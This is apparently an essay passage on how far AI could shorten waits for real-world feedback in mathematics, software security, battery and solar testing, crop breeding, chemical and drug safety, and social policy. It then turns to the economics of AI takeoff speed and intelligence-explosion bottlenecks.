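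The question stayed open for 167 years, but at most a day of that was a fixed wait. People spent the rest looking for the right argument, and AI could shorten that search. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes give a fluid infinite speed. Scientific American writes that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

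Mathematicians will need much longer to understand 17 million lines of code well enough to use its ideas elsewhere. That takes human effort, perhaps with AI explaining the argument, but they don't have to wait for any event in the outside world.

### Software flaws that people missed for decades

In early 2026 Anthropic used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for security flaws in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. In 1998 OpenBSD's programmers added a way for computers to report which pieces of a message had arrived. The code checked that the end of the reported range was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could crash the machine by choosing a start value about two billion places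 away, which made one number seem both too low and too high. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and found several dozen other problems.

The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many video services rely on. Researchers had tested FFmpeg by feeding it millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes, but neither those tests nor any human reviewer had caught the flaw.

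Both flaws were complete on the day a programmer introduced them, and anyone who suspected one could have confirmed it by making the program crash. The 27 years were the time it took for a person or machine to examine the right lines closely enough. A long historical delay is therefore only an upper limit on the fixed wait. The same is true of many delays in drug safety.

Once AI finds flaws quickly, most of the remaining delay is in fixing them. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Human contractors were checking the most serious reports before passing them on, to avoid flooding the maintainers, who then had to write and release a fix. Some of that time looks possible to save, since the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports they had reviewed.

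Other questions about software still depend on feedback from the real world. Nobody can learn in a week whether customers will keep using a program for a year.

### Hastening age with heat

Many products fail because of slow chemical reactions, and heat speeds those reactions up. Engineers estimate by how much with a formula named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius. reliability's *Acceleration factor*, from the manual of a software library, gives it in this form:

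*acceleration = exp[(Eₐ ÷ k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]*

Eₐ is the activation energy, the energy barrier the reaction must overcome, in electronvolts (eV). A higher barrier makes the reaction more sensitive to temperature. The Boltzmann constant, k, is 0.00008617 eV per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.15.

Suppose a part with an activation energy (Eₐ) of 0.7 eV is used at 25 °C and tested at 85 °C, or 298 K and 358 K. Eₐ divided by Boltzmann's constant is about 8,123 K, and the difference between 1/298 and 1/358 is about 0.000562. Multiplying them gives about 4.56, and exp(4.56) is about 96. The part therefore ages about 96 times faster in the test, so ten years of ageing take about 38 days.

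The result is very sensitive to the activation energy, which engineers have to estimate.

| True activation energy | Acceleration at 85 °C | Normal ageing that a 38-day test represents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 7 times | 9 months |
| 0.6 eV | 50 times | 5 years |
| 0.7 eV | 96 times | 10 years |
| 0.8 eV | 184 times | 19 years |

The top row shows how a product can pass the test and still fail early. Suppose it can break down through two reactions, one with an activation energy of 0.7 eV and another with 0.3 eV, and the second would ruin it after three years of normal use. The 38-day test simulates ten years of the first reaction but only nine months of the second, so the product passes. A sound product can also fail the test if high heat causes damage that would never occur in normal use.

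Manufacturers disagree about how far to trust the formula. According to All About Circuits, an electronics website, Texas Instruments describes it as "simple but remarkably accurate", while Linear Technology calls it "a deliberate lie" for predicting how certain voltage components drift with age. Engineers also use other stresses, and Escobar and Meeker (2007) review the statistical models for these tests, including those for high voltage and damage from light.

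### Batteries: predicting life from 50 cycles

A battery loses a little capacity each time it charges and discharges. Its cycle life is the number of cycles before its capacity falls below a set level, here 90% of the original. Full tests run to about 1,000 cycles and take from a few months to years, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data* (2026).

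Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, built an AI system that needs only the first 50 cycles. It has three parts:

- The Learner chooses which cells to build and test, favouring those whose lifetimes it is least sure about.
- The Interpreter uses a physical model of a battery to convert the early measurements into 14 properties of the cell, and tracks how they change over the 50 cycles.
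- The Oracle compares those properties with public records of older batteries that ran until they wore out, and predicts the new cell's cycle life.

The Learner then uses these predictions to estimate the lives of cells that nobody has built.

The researchers trained the system only on small cylindrical cells, then tried it on 123 large cells of eight different designs from Farasis Energy, a battery maker that also funded the work. The system measured 51% of the large cells for 50 cycles each, and its predictions for the whole set were off by 7.2% on average. They estimate that this cut testing time from 1,333 days to 33.

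These early measurements serve the same purpose as a surrogate endpoint in medicine. Batteries are an easier case, because researchers can take cells apart and can run hundreds of them to the end of their lives within a few years, then compare the results with the predictions and improve the model. The test on unfamiliar designs is encouraging, but all eight designs were lithium-ion, and a new chemistry might wear out in a way that doesn't appear in the old records.

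Cycle life is also only part of how a battery ages, because batteries lose capacity even at rest, and electric cars spend about 90% of their time parked. *A decade of insights* (Lam, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examined 232 commercial cells stored at different temperatures, some for more than 13 years. For one type of Panasonic cell, applying the Arrhenius formula to the results at 45 and 60 °C predicted that half-charged cells at 24 °C would fall to 90% of their capacity after 128 weeks, but they took 231 weeks.

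The formula was too pessimistic in that case, which is the safer error, and it worked better for one of the other cell types. But some cells aged slowly for a long time and then much faster, and a short test can easily end before the aging speeds up. A month of testing can show which design survives more cycles, but to learn how a new cell will hold up over ten years in a parked car, researchers still have to store some cells for years or accept a large margin of error.

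### Solar panels that passed the test and cracked

The backsheet of a solar panel is the plastic layer that insulates its rear. Around 2010, manufacturers began using a cheaper and more recyclable kind made of polyamide. They installed 11 to 12 gigawatts of panels with polyamide backsheets between 2010 and 2015, and many of the backsheets cracked after only four to seven years, according to *Minimizing crack propagation in cracked PV backsheets* (2022). Cracked backsheets can cause electric shocks. *Towards validation of combined-accelerated stress testing through failure analysis* (Owen-Bellini, Moffitt and colleagues, 2021) reports that one widely used type, called AAA, had a failure rate above 90% within seven years. The company that made AAA went bankrupt.

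The standard tests did not reproduce the cracks. *Correlation of Advanced Accelerated Stress Testing with Polyamide-Based Photovoltaic Backsheet Field-Failures* attributes this to combinations or sequences of stress that the tests left out. Outdoors, ultraviolet light gradually made the plastic brittle, and shrinking in the cold or bending could then tear it. Heat without light leaves the plastic tough, so a test needs both ultraviolet light and either cold or bending to reproduce the cracks.

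Owen-Bellini and colleagues put small panels in a chamber that combined light, heat, cold, humidity, water spray and mechanical pressure. After 184 days a backsheet had cracked in the same way as some in the field, with similar chemical changes. The earliest failures outdoors took four years, so the chamber was about eight times faster, far short of 96 times. This is partly because its designers gave up speed to make the result more believable. They avoid any level of stress that wouldn't occur in nature, because harsher conditions could create failures that no real panel would suffer.

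If manufacturers had had that chamber in 2010, they could have found the problem in about six months, so in hindsight most of the delay was avoidable. AI could help with the next material by simulating how stresses combine and suggesting which sequences to test. But the researchers who reproduced these cracks already knew what they were looking for. If a plastic fails in some new way, manufacturers can only learn whether the chamber missed anything by checking panels that have spent years outdoors.

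### Crops: why more fields can't replace more years

A new wheat variety typically takes about ten years to develop. Breeders cross two parent plants, grow about five generations until the offspring breed true, and then compare the best lines in field trials over several seasons.

Plant breeders can shorten the time between generations. In the 1940s, Norman Borlaug roughly halved breeding time by moving seed between two regions of Mexico to grow two crops a year. In 2018, researchers in Australia and Britain described growing up to six generations of spring wheat a year indoors, under lamps lit for 22 hours a day. AI can also use DNA to predict which offspring are worth keeping, which could reduce the number of crosses needed.

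The field trials are harder to shorten, because a variety that does well in a wet year may do badly in a dry one. The uncertainty in a variety's measured advantage is roughly:

*error² = (variation between years)² ÷ years + (variation between sites)² ÷ (years × sites)*

Suppose a crop variety's advantage over its rivals varies by 4 percentage points from year to year because of the weather, and by another 6 from site to site. Adding test sites reduces only the uncertainty that comes from differences between sites.

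| Trial | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 year, 9 sites | 4.5 points |
| 1 year, 900 sites | 4.0 points |
| 4 years, 9 sites | 2.2 points |

Testing at nine sites for three more years reduces the error far more than adding 891 sites in the same year. Breeders can avoid some of the wait by planting in both hemispheres or in regions with different weather, but the farther away they plant, the less the soil, day length and diseases resemble those where farmers will grow the crop. Wheat is also among the faster crops, while an apple breeder may wait several years for a seedling to bear its first fruit.

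Some problems with a crop variety appear only once it is widely planted, so small trials can't reproduce them. For example, a gene that protects wheat from a fungus can stop working when the fungus evolves, and this becomes more likely as farmers plant more wheat with that gene.

### Industrial chemicals: CFCs and PFAS

Chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928, and they seemed exceptionally safe because they weren't flammable or toxic. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs two years later.

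It seems that AI could have eliminated nearly all of the 46-year delay before the warning. Molina and Rowland reached their conclusion from the properties of the molecules and laboratory measurements, before anyone had seen damage to the ozone layer. Sydney Chapman had published the basic chemistry of ozone in 1930. A capable AI with access to a laboratory might have identified the danger decades earlier if someone had asked it where the gas would go.

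Models at the time got the size and location of the ozone loss wrong. They predicted a slow, modest loss and left out reactions on icy clouds above the poles, which turned out to cause the Antarctic hole. Scientists found the hole by measuring ozone year after year. AI might have identified the missing reactions, but researchers would still have needed measurements to know whether it had missed any other important ones.

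The ozone layer also takes decades to recover, because one of the main CFCs stays in the air for about a century. United Nations scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066, almost 80 years after governments acted.

PFAS are a family of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick and waterproof products. DuPont began using one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon in 1951. By 1976, researchers had found signs of PFAS in the blood of ordinary Americans. It took until 2012 for a scientific panel, set up after a lawsuit, to conclude that PFOA was probably linked to kidney and testicular cancer. The panel drew on data from about 69,000 people who lived near a DuPont plant.

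The panel's work took about seven years and could have begun much earlier, because thousands of people had already been exposed for decades. Cancers take years to develop, which explains some of the 61 years between first use and the panel's conclusion, but much of the delay occurred because nobody had followed the people exposed. AI could help by flagging chemicals that persist in the body and by searching health records for unusual illness around factories, but it couldn't have shown in 1955 how many cancers would appear by 1980.

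The wait did not slow the spread of the product in either case. The benefits were obvious immediately, so companies sold the chemicals while the harm was still unknown. Faster design could add to this problem. If industry introduces 100 new chemicals a year and a late harm takes 20 years to appear, 2,000 chemicals are in use before the first one shows it. At ten times the pace, the number is 20,000.

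### Schooling and social policy

Between 1994 and 1998, a US government experiment called Moving to Opportunity used a lottery to offer some of 4,600 families in public housing a voucher they could use only in low-poverty neighbourhoods. An official evaluation in 2011 found that moving had not raised the parents' earnings. In 2016, the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz used tax records to study the children, who were by then old enough to work. Those who had moved before the age of 13 earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families had received no voucher. Children who were older when they moved showed no such gain.

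The analysis was fast once the data existed, but nobody could have measured those earnings in 2001, when the younger children were still at school. A government can run hundreds of such experiments at once, but it would still have to wait for the children to grow up.

Early test scores are the obvious substitute for long-term results, but they can mislead. Researchers in Tennessee followed about 3,000 children from poor families who had applied to the state's free preschools, many of which chose pupils by lottery. The children who won places were ahead at the end of the preschool year, but by sixth grade they had fallen behind those who lost the lottery. A government that judged the programme after one year would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one that waited seven years.

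AI could save the most time here by studying past policy changes. Countries have changed school starting ages, class sizes and welfare rules for a century, and the people affected are now adults. Linking old school records to tax and health data could answer some questions without a new wait. Comparing places that changed their rules with places that didn't gives weaker evidence than a lottery, because the places often differed in other ways too.

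Researchers can't use old records to measure the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. If a child starts school with an AI tutor in 2026 at the age of six, researchers can't measure her income at 25 until 2045. The labour market may have changed so much by then that the result is little use for predicting how an AI tutor would affect the incomes of children starting school that year.

### Do slow fields hold back the fast ones?

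In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, and to have less effect where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and high-energy physics. They argue that the slow fields don't set the overall pace, because it is an average across fields. Even if medicine made no progress, enough progress elsewhere could add up to a century's worth in a decade.

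They also model what happens when experiments increasingly have to follow one another. In one version, each tenfold increase in the number of researchers adds the same amount to the rate of progress instead of multiplying it. Ten million times as many AI researchers then make progress about 13 times faster. That is still a large speedup, but each extra researcher adds little once most of the remaining work is waiting for experiments to finish.

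Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, put more weight on bottlenecks, since testing can hold back a project even when AI generates excellent designs. They cite a calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which the slowest tasks limit the whole economy. If AI did all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, infinitely well, output would rise by only 50% because, by Amdahl's law again, the other two-thirds of the work would still run at its old speed.

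The right view depends on whether the fast work is useful by itself. A new theorem or a repaired program doesn't need results from a 15-year school study, so averaging makes sense across fields like these. The slow step matters much more within one product. An instant design is of little use for a solar panel that must last 25 years if nobody can tell whether its backsheet will crack.

### Estimates by field

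The table applies the formula for the remaining wait to one round of work in each field. The delays in the second column come from the cases described so far. The other columns are rough estimates made for this comparison, and no study has tested them.

| Field | Typical delay | What AI could remove | Remaining wait (own estimate) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Years to centuries | Nearly all of it, if the proof is in a form computers can check | Minutes to a day | High |
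| Software flaws | Up to decades | The search, and much of the repair | Minutes to days | High |
| Battery cycle life | Months to 4 years | Over 90% of testing time | About a month | Medium |
| Solar panel lifetime | 4 to 7 years for the backsheet cracks | Poorly chosen tests | 6 months to 3 years | Low to medium |
| New wheat variety | About 10 years | Unpromising crosses, and some generations | 3 to 4 years | Medium |
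| Medicine: benefits and early harms | About 10 years of trials | Most recruitment delays, paperwork and gaps between trials | 1 to 3 years | Medium |
| Medicine: late harms | Years to decades | Slow reporting and analysis | 1 to 20 years or more | High that a wait remains, low on its length |
| Industrial chemicals that cause cancer | About 60 years for PFOA | Failure to monitor the people exposed | 4 to 30 years or more | Low |
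| Schooling and social policy | About 20 years | Slow data collection and analysis | 15 to 20 years | High |

- **Mathematics and software.** The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day to check, and a program that crashes confirms a flaw almost at once. The estimate for software allows a few days to test a repair.
- **Batteries.** The month is the 33 days that Zhang and colleagues needed. It doesn't cover ageing in storage, which could still take years to measure.
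- **Solar panels.** The combined test took six months to reproduce a known failure. If it is eight times faster than the outdoors for other failures too, simulating a 25-year life takes about three years.
- **Wheat.** Five generations indoors take ten months, and two or three seasons of field trials follow.
- **Medicine, benefits and early harms.** The earlier estimate of 52 months, without recruitment or gaps between trials, falls to about 33 without regulatory review and the start-up time of one trial. The lower limit of one year is for a highly effective drug.
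- **Medicine, late harms.** The range runs from the first Skysona cancer, at 14 months, to the DES cancers, at about 20 years.
- **Industrial chemicals.** The range runs from the four-year minimum latency for most solid cancers to the 32-year median for mesothelioma. Harm to the atmosphere could take longer or, as with CFCs, chemists might predict some of it in advance.
- **Schooling.** A ten-year-old needs 15 years to reach 25, the age at which the economists measured earnings in Moving to Opportunity, and a child starting school needs almost 20.

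## Do real-world delays slow an AI takeoff?

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and forecasters disagree about whether it would last months or decades. They are often discussing three different claims:

1. AI abilities will rise fast.
2. New physical technologies will follow fast.
3. Human welfare will improve fast.

The years it takes to learn that a drug is harmful matter mainly for human welfare. A drug can't lengthen lives until people take it, but a company can train a better AI model without treating patients. Similar delays affect physical technologies that have to last for decades, such as solar panels. AI research also has delays, but most are much shorter.

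### What does AI research have to wait for?

AI companies already use AI for much of their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work by itself, with only broad human oversight, in March 2026, and 26% by August.

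If AI takes over the rest of AI research, better AI could build still better AI, and progress that would have taken years might take months. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. In a software intelligence explosion, the improvements come from better software alone, without more chips. This version has the shortest delays because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

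The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the "generation time". It is the feedback delay of AI research, and it varies widely, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. A better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months to show results. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops probably run out of improvements soon, because a better scaffold can add only a limited amount to what an unchanged model can do.

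Some simple models of an intelligence explosion predict infinite ability by a particular date. Ord proves that this can't happen unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero. He illustrates this shrinking with a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

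Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. After four years, computers are 32 times faster instead of infinitely fast, and they then get 16 times faster every year. The minimum wait rules out infinite speed, which hardly anyone in the field expects, but it still allows extremely fast growth. It also doesn't limit how much AI improves in each cycle of the loop.

The longest wait in software research appears to be the training run, which can take three months or more. To see how much that matters, compare it with the speed that Chan and colleagues think possible. They start from this ratio:

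*r = gain from adding researchers ÷ rate at which new ideas get harder to find*

If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. Estimates of *r* from historical data in three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues combine these with an estimate that better software currently doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after nine doublings, which would take about a year and a half.

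If no other bottleneck gets in the way, each doubling from the third onward takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. But if every doubling needed its own three-month training run, there could be only four a year, which is 1.5 times today's pace instead of ten times.

That is a pessimistic extreme, because one run can include several improvements at once, more efficient training can make the run shorter, and developers can keep improving a model after its main training. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much training runs would slow progress, or on how much these workarounds can help. The estimates of *r* are also uncertain, and in two of the three areas the 90% range includes values below 1. The data come from years when computing was also growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from more chips.

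### Can millions of AI researchers work at once?

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an AI as capable as an expert needs no more computing power to run than today's models. It is less clear how much 20 million researchers could achieve working at the same time.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, built a model of this problem. A company that doubles everything it uses to make cars can make at least twice as many, because it can build a second identical factory. Research is different, since a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, therefore puts a limit on the amount of research that can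 usefully happen at once:

*useful research effort = the smaller of (effort available) and (effort that can work in parallel)*

Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator would let them run more of those tests in parallel. Trammell calls tools like this "parallelization technology", and he counts Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents as another example.

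In standard models, enough researchers can produce progress at any speed, despite diminishing returns. Trammell's model limits that speed, and the outcome depends on how fast the limit rises once AI does the research.

| How fast the limit on parallel work rises | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | It accelerates as the standard models predict |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology advances | It still explodes, but more slowly |
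| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may be faster than today, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has a limit of this kind. First, many computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but, unlike faster chips, don't shorten any single experiment. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine them.

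AI systems doing research should coordinate more easily than people do, because they can share code and records instantly and don't need years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Still, he thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

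The limit applies only to gains from having more researchers. Each AI researcher could also become more intelligent, and might then need fewer experiments to reach the same result.

Nobody knows which of the three cases describes AI research. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, but no past field's workforce has grown a thousandfold in a few years. He proposes giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed period. The experiment would be quick and fairly cheap, and its results would be better evidence about takeoff speed than any data on drug safety.

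### Could computing run short?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If the number of chips stays the same while the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold, progress depends on whether better thinking can make up for a lack of experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, which describes how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can largely make up for scarce computing, but if it is below 1, scarce computing eventually holds back progress however many researchers there are.

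Their two models produced opposite results. In the first, they compared researchers with total computing and found an elasticity of 2.58. In the second, they compared researchers with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and found an elasticity of about zero. Computing became much cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew so quickly that a full-scale experiment became more expensive.

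Suppose a company has a third as much computing for research as it uses to train its largest model. It can't run even one full-scale experiment, but it can run 333 at a thousandth of the scale. That is plenty if small experiments reliably predict what works in large models. Otherwise, millions of AI researchers will have to wait for time on a few large machines.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no figures for how much computing each company used for research. They assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant in the second model, so its result deserves less weight.

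Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on computing mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and might learn to do it better, but some improvements work only at large scale. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) similarly calls very rapid progress after full automation "quite plausible" and says the known bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent it. That seems fair. The waits in AI research could make a takeoff last years instead of months, but nobody has shown that they will, and none is nearly as long as the decade it can take for a drug's harm to appear.

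### How long would new physical technologies take?

Some forecasters expect physical technology to change almost as quickly as AI. Epoch AI quotes Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher who expects a civilisation of superhuman AIs to develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two. This prediction holds only if AI abilities rise extremely fast and a shortage of skilled researchers is the main obstacle to such inventions. Epoch AI argues that people have studied the first condition carefully but almost nobody has studied the second.

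It proposes that researchers estimate the time for one technology at a time, in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself and launches them onwards.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they run, and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

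Researchers could then change the assumptions and compare the answers. For example, they could estimate how long a billion human-level AIs would take to develop nanotechnology if they thought at human speed, and how long if they thought a hundred times faster. If most of the time went into building and testing prototypes, the two estimates would be close.

Epoch AI could find only one public example of such an estimate. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that its capacity could double in weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates a much slower doubling for factories. New power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, although Tesla finished one in Shanghai in ten months. If automated factories took two years to copy themselves and spent three-quarters of their capacity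 doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years. Both doubling times are rough guesses about different machines, but the gap between them is a good reason to estimate each technology separately, as Epoch AI proposes.

Epoch AI argues that researchers can find an upper limit on how long a superintelligence would need to develop a technology, even if nobody can predict what it would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop the technology in three years, smarter ones could presumably do it at least as quickly. This method doesn't give a lower limit, because even if the human-level AIs would need thirty years, a superintelligence might need less.

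Engineers have sometimes been right long before anyone could build what they described. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI, which cites this example, admits that it picked successful ones. The example also shows a limit of the method, since Tsiolkovsky could not have used his equation to predict how many rockets would explode during development.

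Each failure usually means another round of building and testing, so a useful forecast would estimate how many rounds remain and how long each will take. Engineers in the relevant field can estimate these better than AI researchers can.

Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress very much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and companies have to comply with regulations. They don't estimate how likely this outcome is.

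### Why do many economists expect slow gains?

The most detailed economic argument for a slow transformation is in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which models the economy as a set of tasks that all depend on each other. Tasks that improve slowly become "weak links" and hold back total output, however fast the others improve. For example, a care home with perfect medical software still needs someone to help a confused resident through the night.

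Suppose AI does a share *s* of the economy's work infinitely well and nothing else changes. Output then rises by this factor:

*new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))ᵏ, where k = σ ÷ (1 − σ)*

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so if σ is 0.5, infinitely good software would add only about 2% to output. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of the economy. The table shows how much doing all of that work infinitely well would add to output.

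| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's choice) | About 18% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |

When σ is 0.5, the formula matches Amdahl's law and gives the 50% gain that Agrawal and colleagues cite. The gain is very sensitive to σ and would be infinite at a σ of 1.

These figures describe a single jump, but Jones and Tonetti also simulate machines taking over more tasks over time, including research tasks. If automation continues as it has across US business since 1950, economic growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Income becomes infinite only if machines can eventually do every task.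 If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve.

Both simulations are based on past rates of automation, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this measurement "heroic", and halving the estimated rate changes several of their historical results considerably. More importantly, AI has never been able to do most cognitive work. If it soon can, past rates could be a poor guide to future automation even if the theory of weak links is right.

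*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) makes roughly this objection. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it expects automation to arrive earlier than Jones assumes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take production bottlenecks. The two sides could agree on the formula and still disagree about when machines will do jobs such as rewiring old buildings or looking after small children.

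The model also doesn't directly measure feedback delays. Its weak links are mostly jobs that people still do, and it weights each task by its cost. Waiting ten years to see whether a treatment causes cancer costs little compared with manufacturing and selling it, so the wait would get little weight in such a model, even though no robot can shorten it. And output is an imperfect measure of welfare, since a cheap pill that prevented dementia could greatly improve millions of lives while adding little to GDP.

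### Could a century of progress fit into a decade?

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years rests largely on how he thinks biology advances. He argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new tools or techniques such as gene editing. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, the discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He also thinks most of them don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue hundreds at once.

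In a passage that Lockwood quotes and agrees with on a personal website, however, Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". Both would mean progress at about 100 times the normal speed, but a single year leaves less time for experiments that must be done in sequence. Parallel work increases the number of discoveries without shortening the longest chain of experiments. Four successive year-long rounds of testing fit into five to ten years but not into one, no matter how many other projects are under way.

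Some critics think Amodei overestimates how much AI will speed up progress, and others think he underestimates it. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen expects slower progress because he sees human imperfections, institutions and laws as tighter constraints than Amodei does. A participant in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident the bottlenecks are unavoidable, because AI could devote more thought to them than civilisation has ever given any subject. That is a good reason to expect some bottlenecks to disappear, but it is a weaker argument about ten-year outcomes in people, because the question is what happens after ten years.

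MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade for technology as a whole. They calculate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. Even in their conservative scenario, AI increases research effort ten-million-fold, which would be enough for over 300 years of progress if research required only thinking.

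They then allow for experiments and equipment by supposing that a century of progress needs ten times more research effort. Their conclusion still holds by a wide margin, but the factor of ten is an assumption. This adjustment also treats extra thinking as a substitute for slow experiments. That is reasonable if an experiment is badly designed or AI can replace it with old data, but not if it requires a fixed wait, which stays the same length however much thinking increases.

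MacAskill and Moorhouse make a better point in a footnote, that a lag of a few years would delay the century of progress without cancelling it. If every new treatment needs three years of trials, those designed in 2030 arrive in 2033 and those designed in 2031 arrive in 2034. If AI designs ten times as many each year, ten times as many arrive each year, three years later, provided there are enough patients and clinics to test them. The wait lowers the *rate* of progress only when the next design depends on the results of the last.

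In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on improvements in AI. They still consider AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research.

Amodei agrees that adoption takes time but thinks it will be much faster than for earlier technologies. He told Patel that individual programmers and start-ups adopt Anthropic's coding tool many months before large companies, which need approval from their lawyers and security staff. Even so, Anthropic's yearly revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and at least $9 billion in 2025. Adoption is probably near its fastest for software that a customer can install in minutes, and nearer its slowest for a hospital that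 has to retrain its staff. Unlike a ten-year follow-up, organisational delays can shrink if people have a strong enough reason to hurry.

### Who has to wait for the answer?

Long delays in learning about harm would slow a takeoff only if people held back because of them, and history gives little reason to expect that they would. Companies sold CFCs for more than 40 years before anyone warned about the ozone layer, and doctors gave DES to pregnant women for decades before anyone linked it to cancer.

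In a hypothetical case, nobody waits for real-world feedback before using new treatments. For 30 years, 50 new treatments reach patients each year, and all of them stay in use. AI then raises the number to 500 a year.

| | Before the increase | 10 years later | 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments in use | 1,500 | 6,500 | 11,500 |
| In use for at least 10 years | 1,000 | 1,500 | 6,500 |
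| In use for less than 10 years | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share with a 10-year record | 67% | 23% | 57% |

During the first decade, people invent and use new treatments faster, so the number without a ten-year record grows tenfold, but the number with one grows exactly as it would have without AI. The number of treatments that people know to be safe over ten years starts to grow faster only when the first of the new treatments reach their tenth year.

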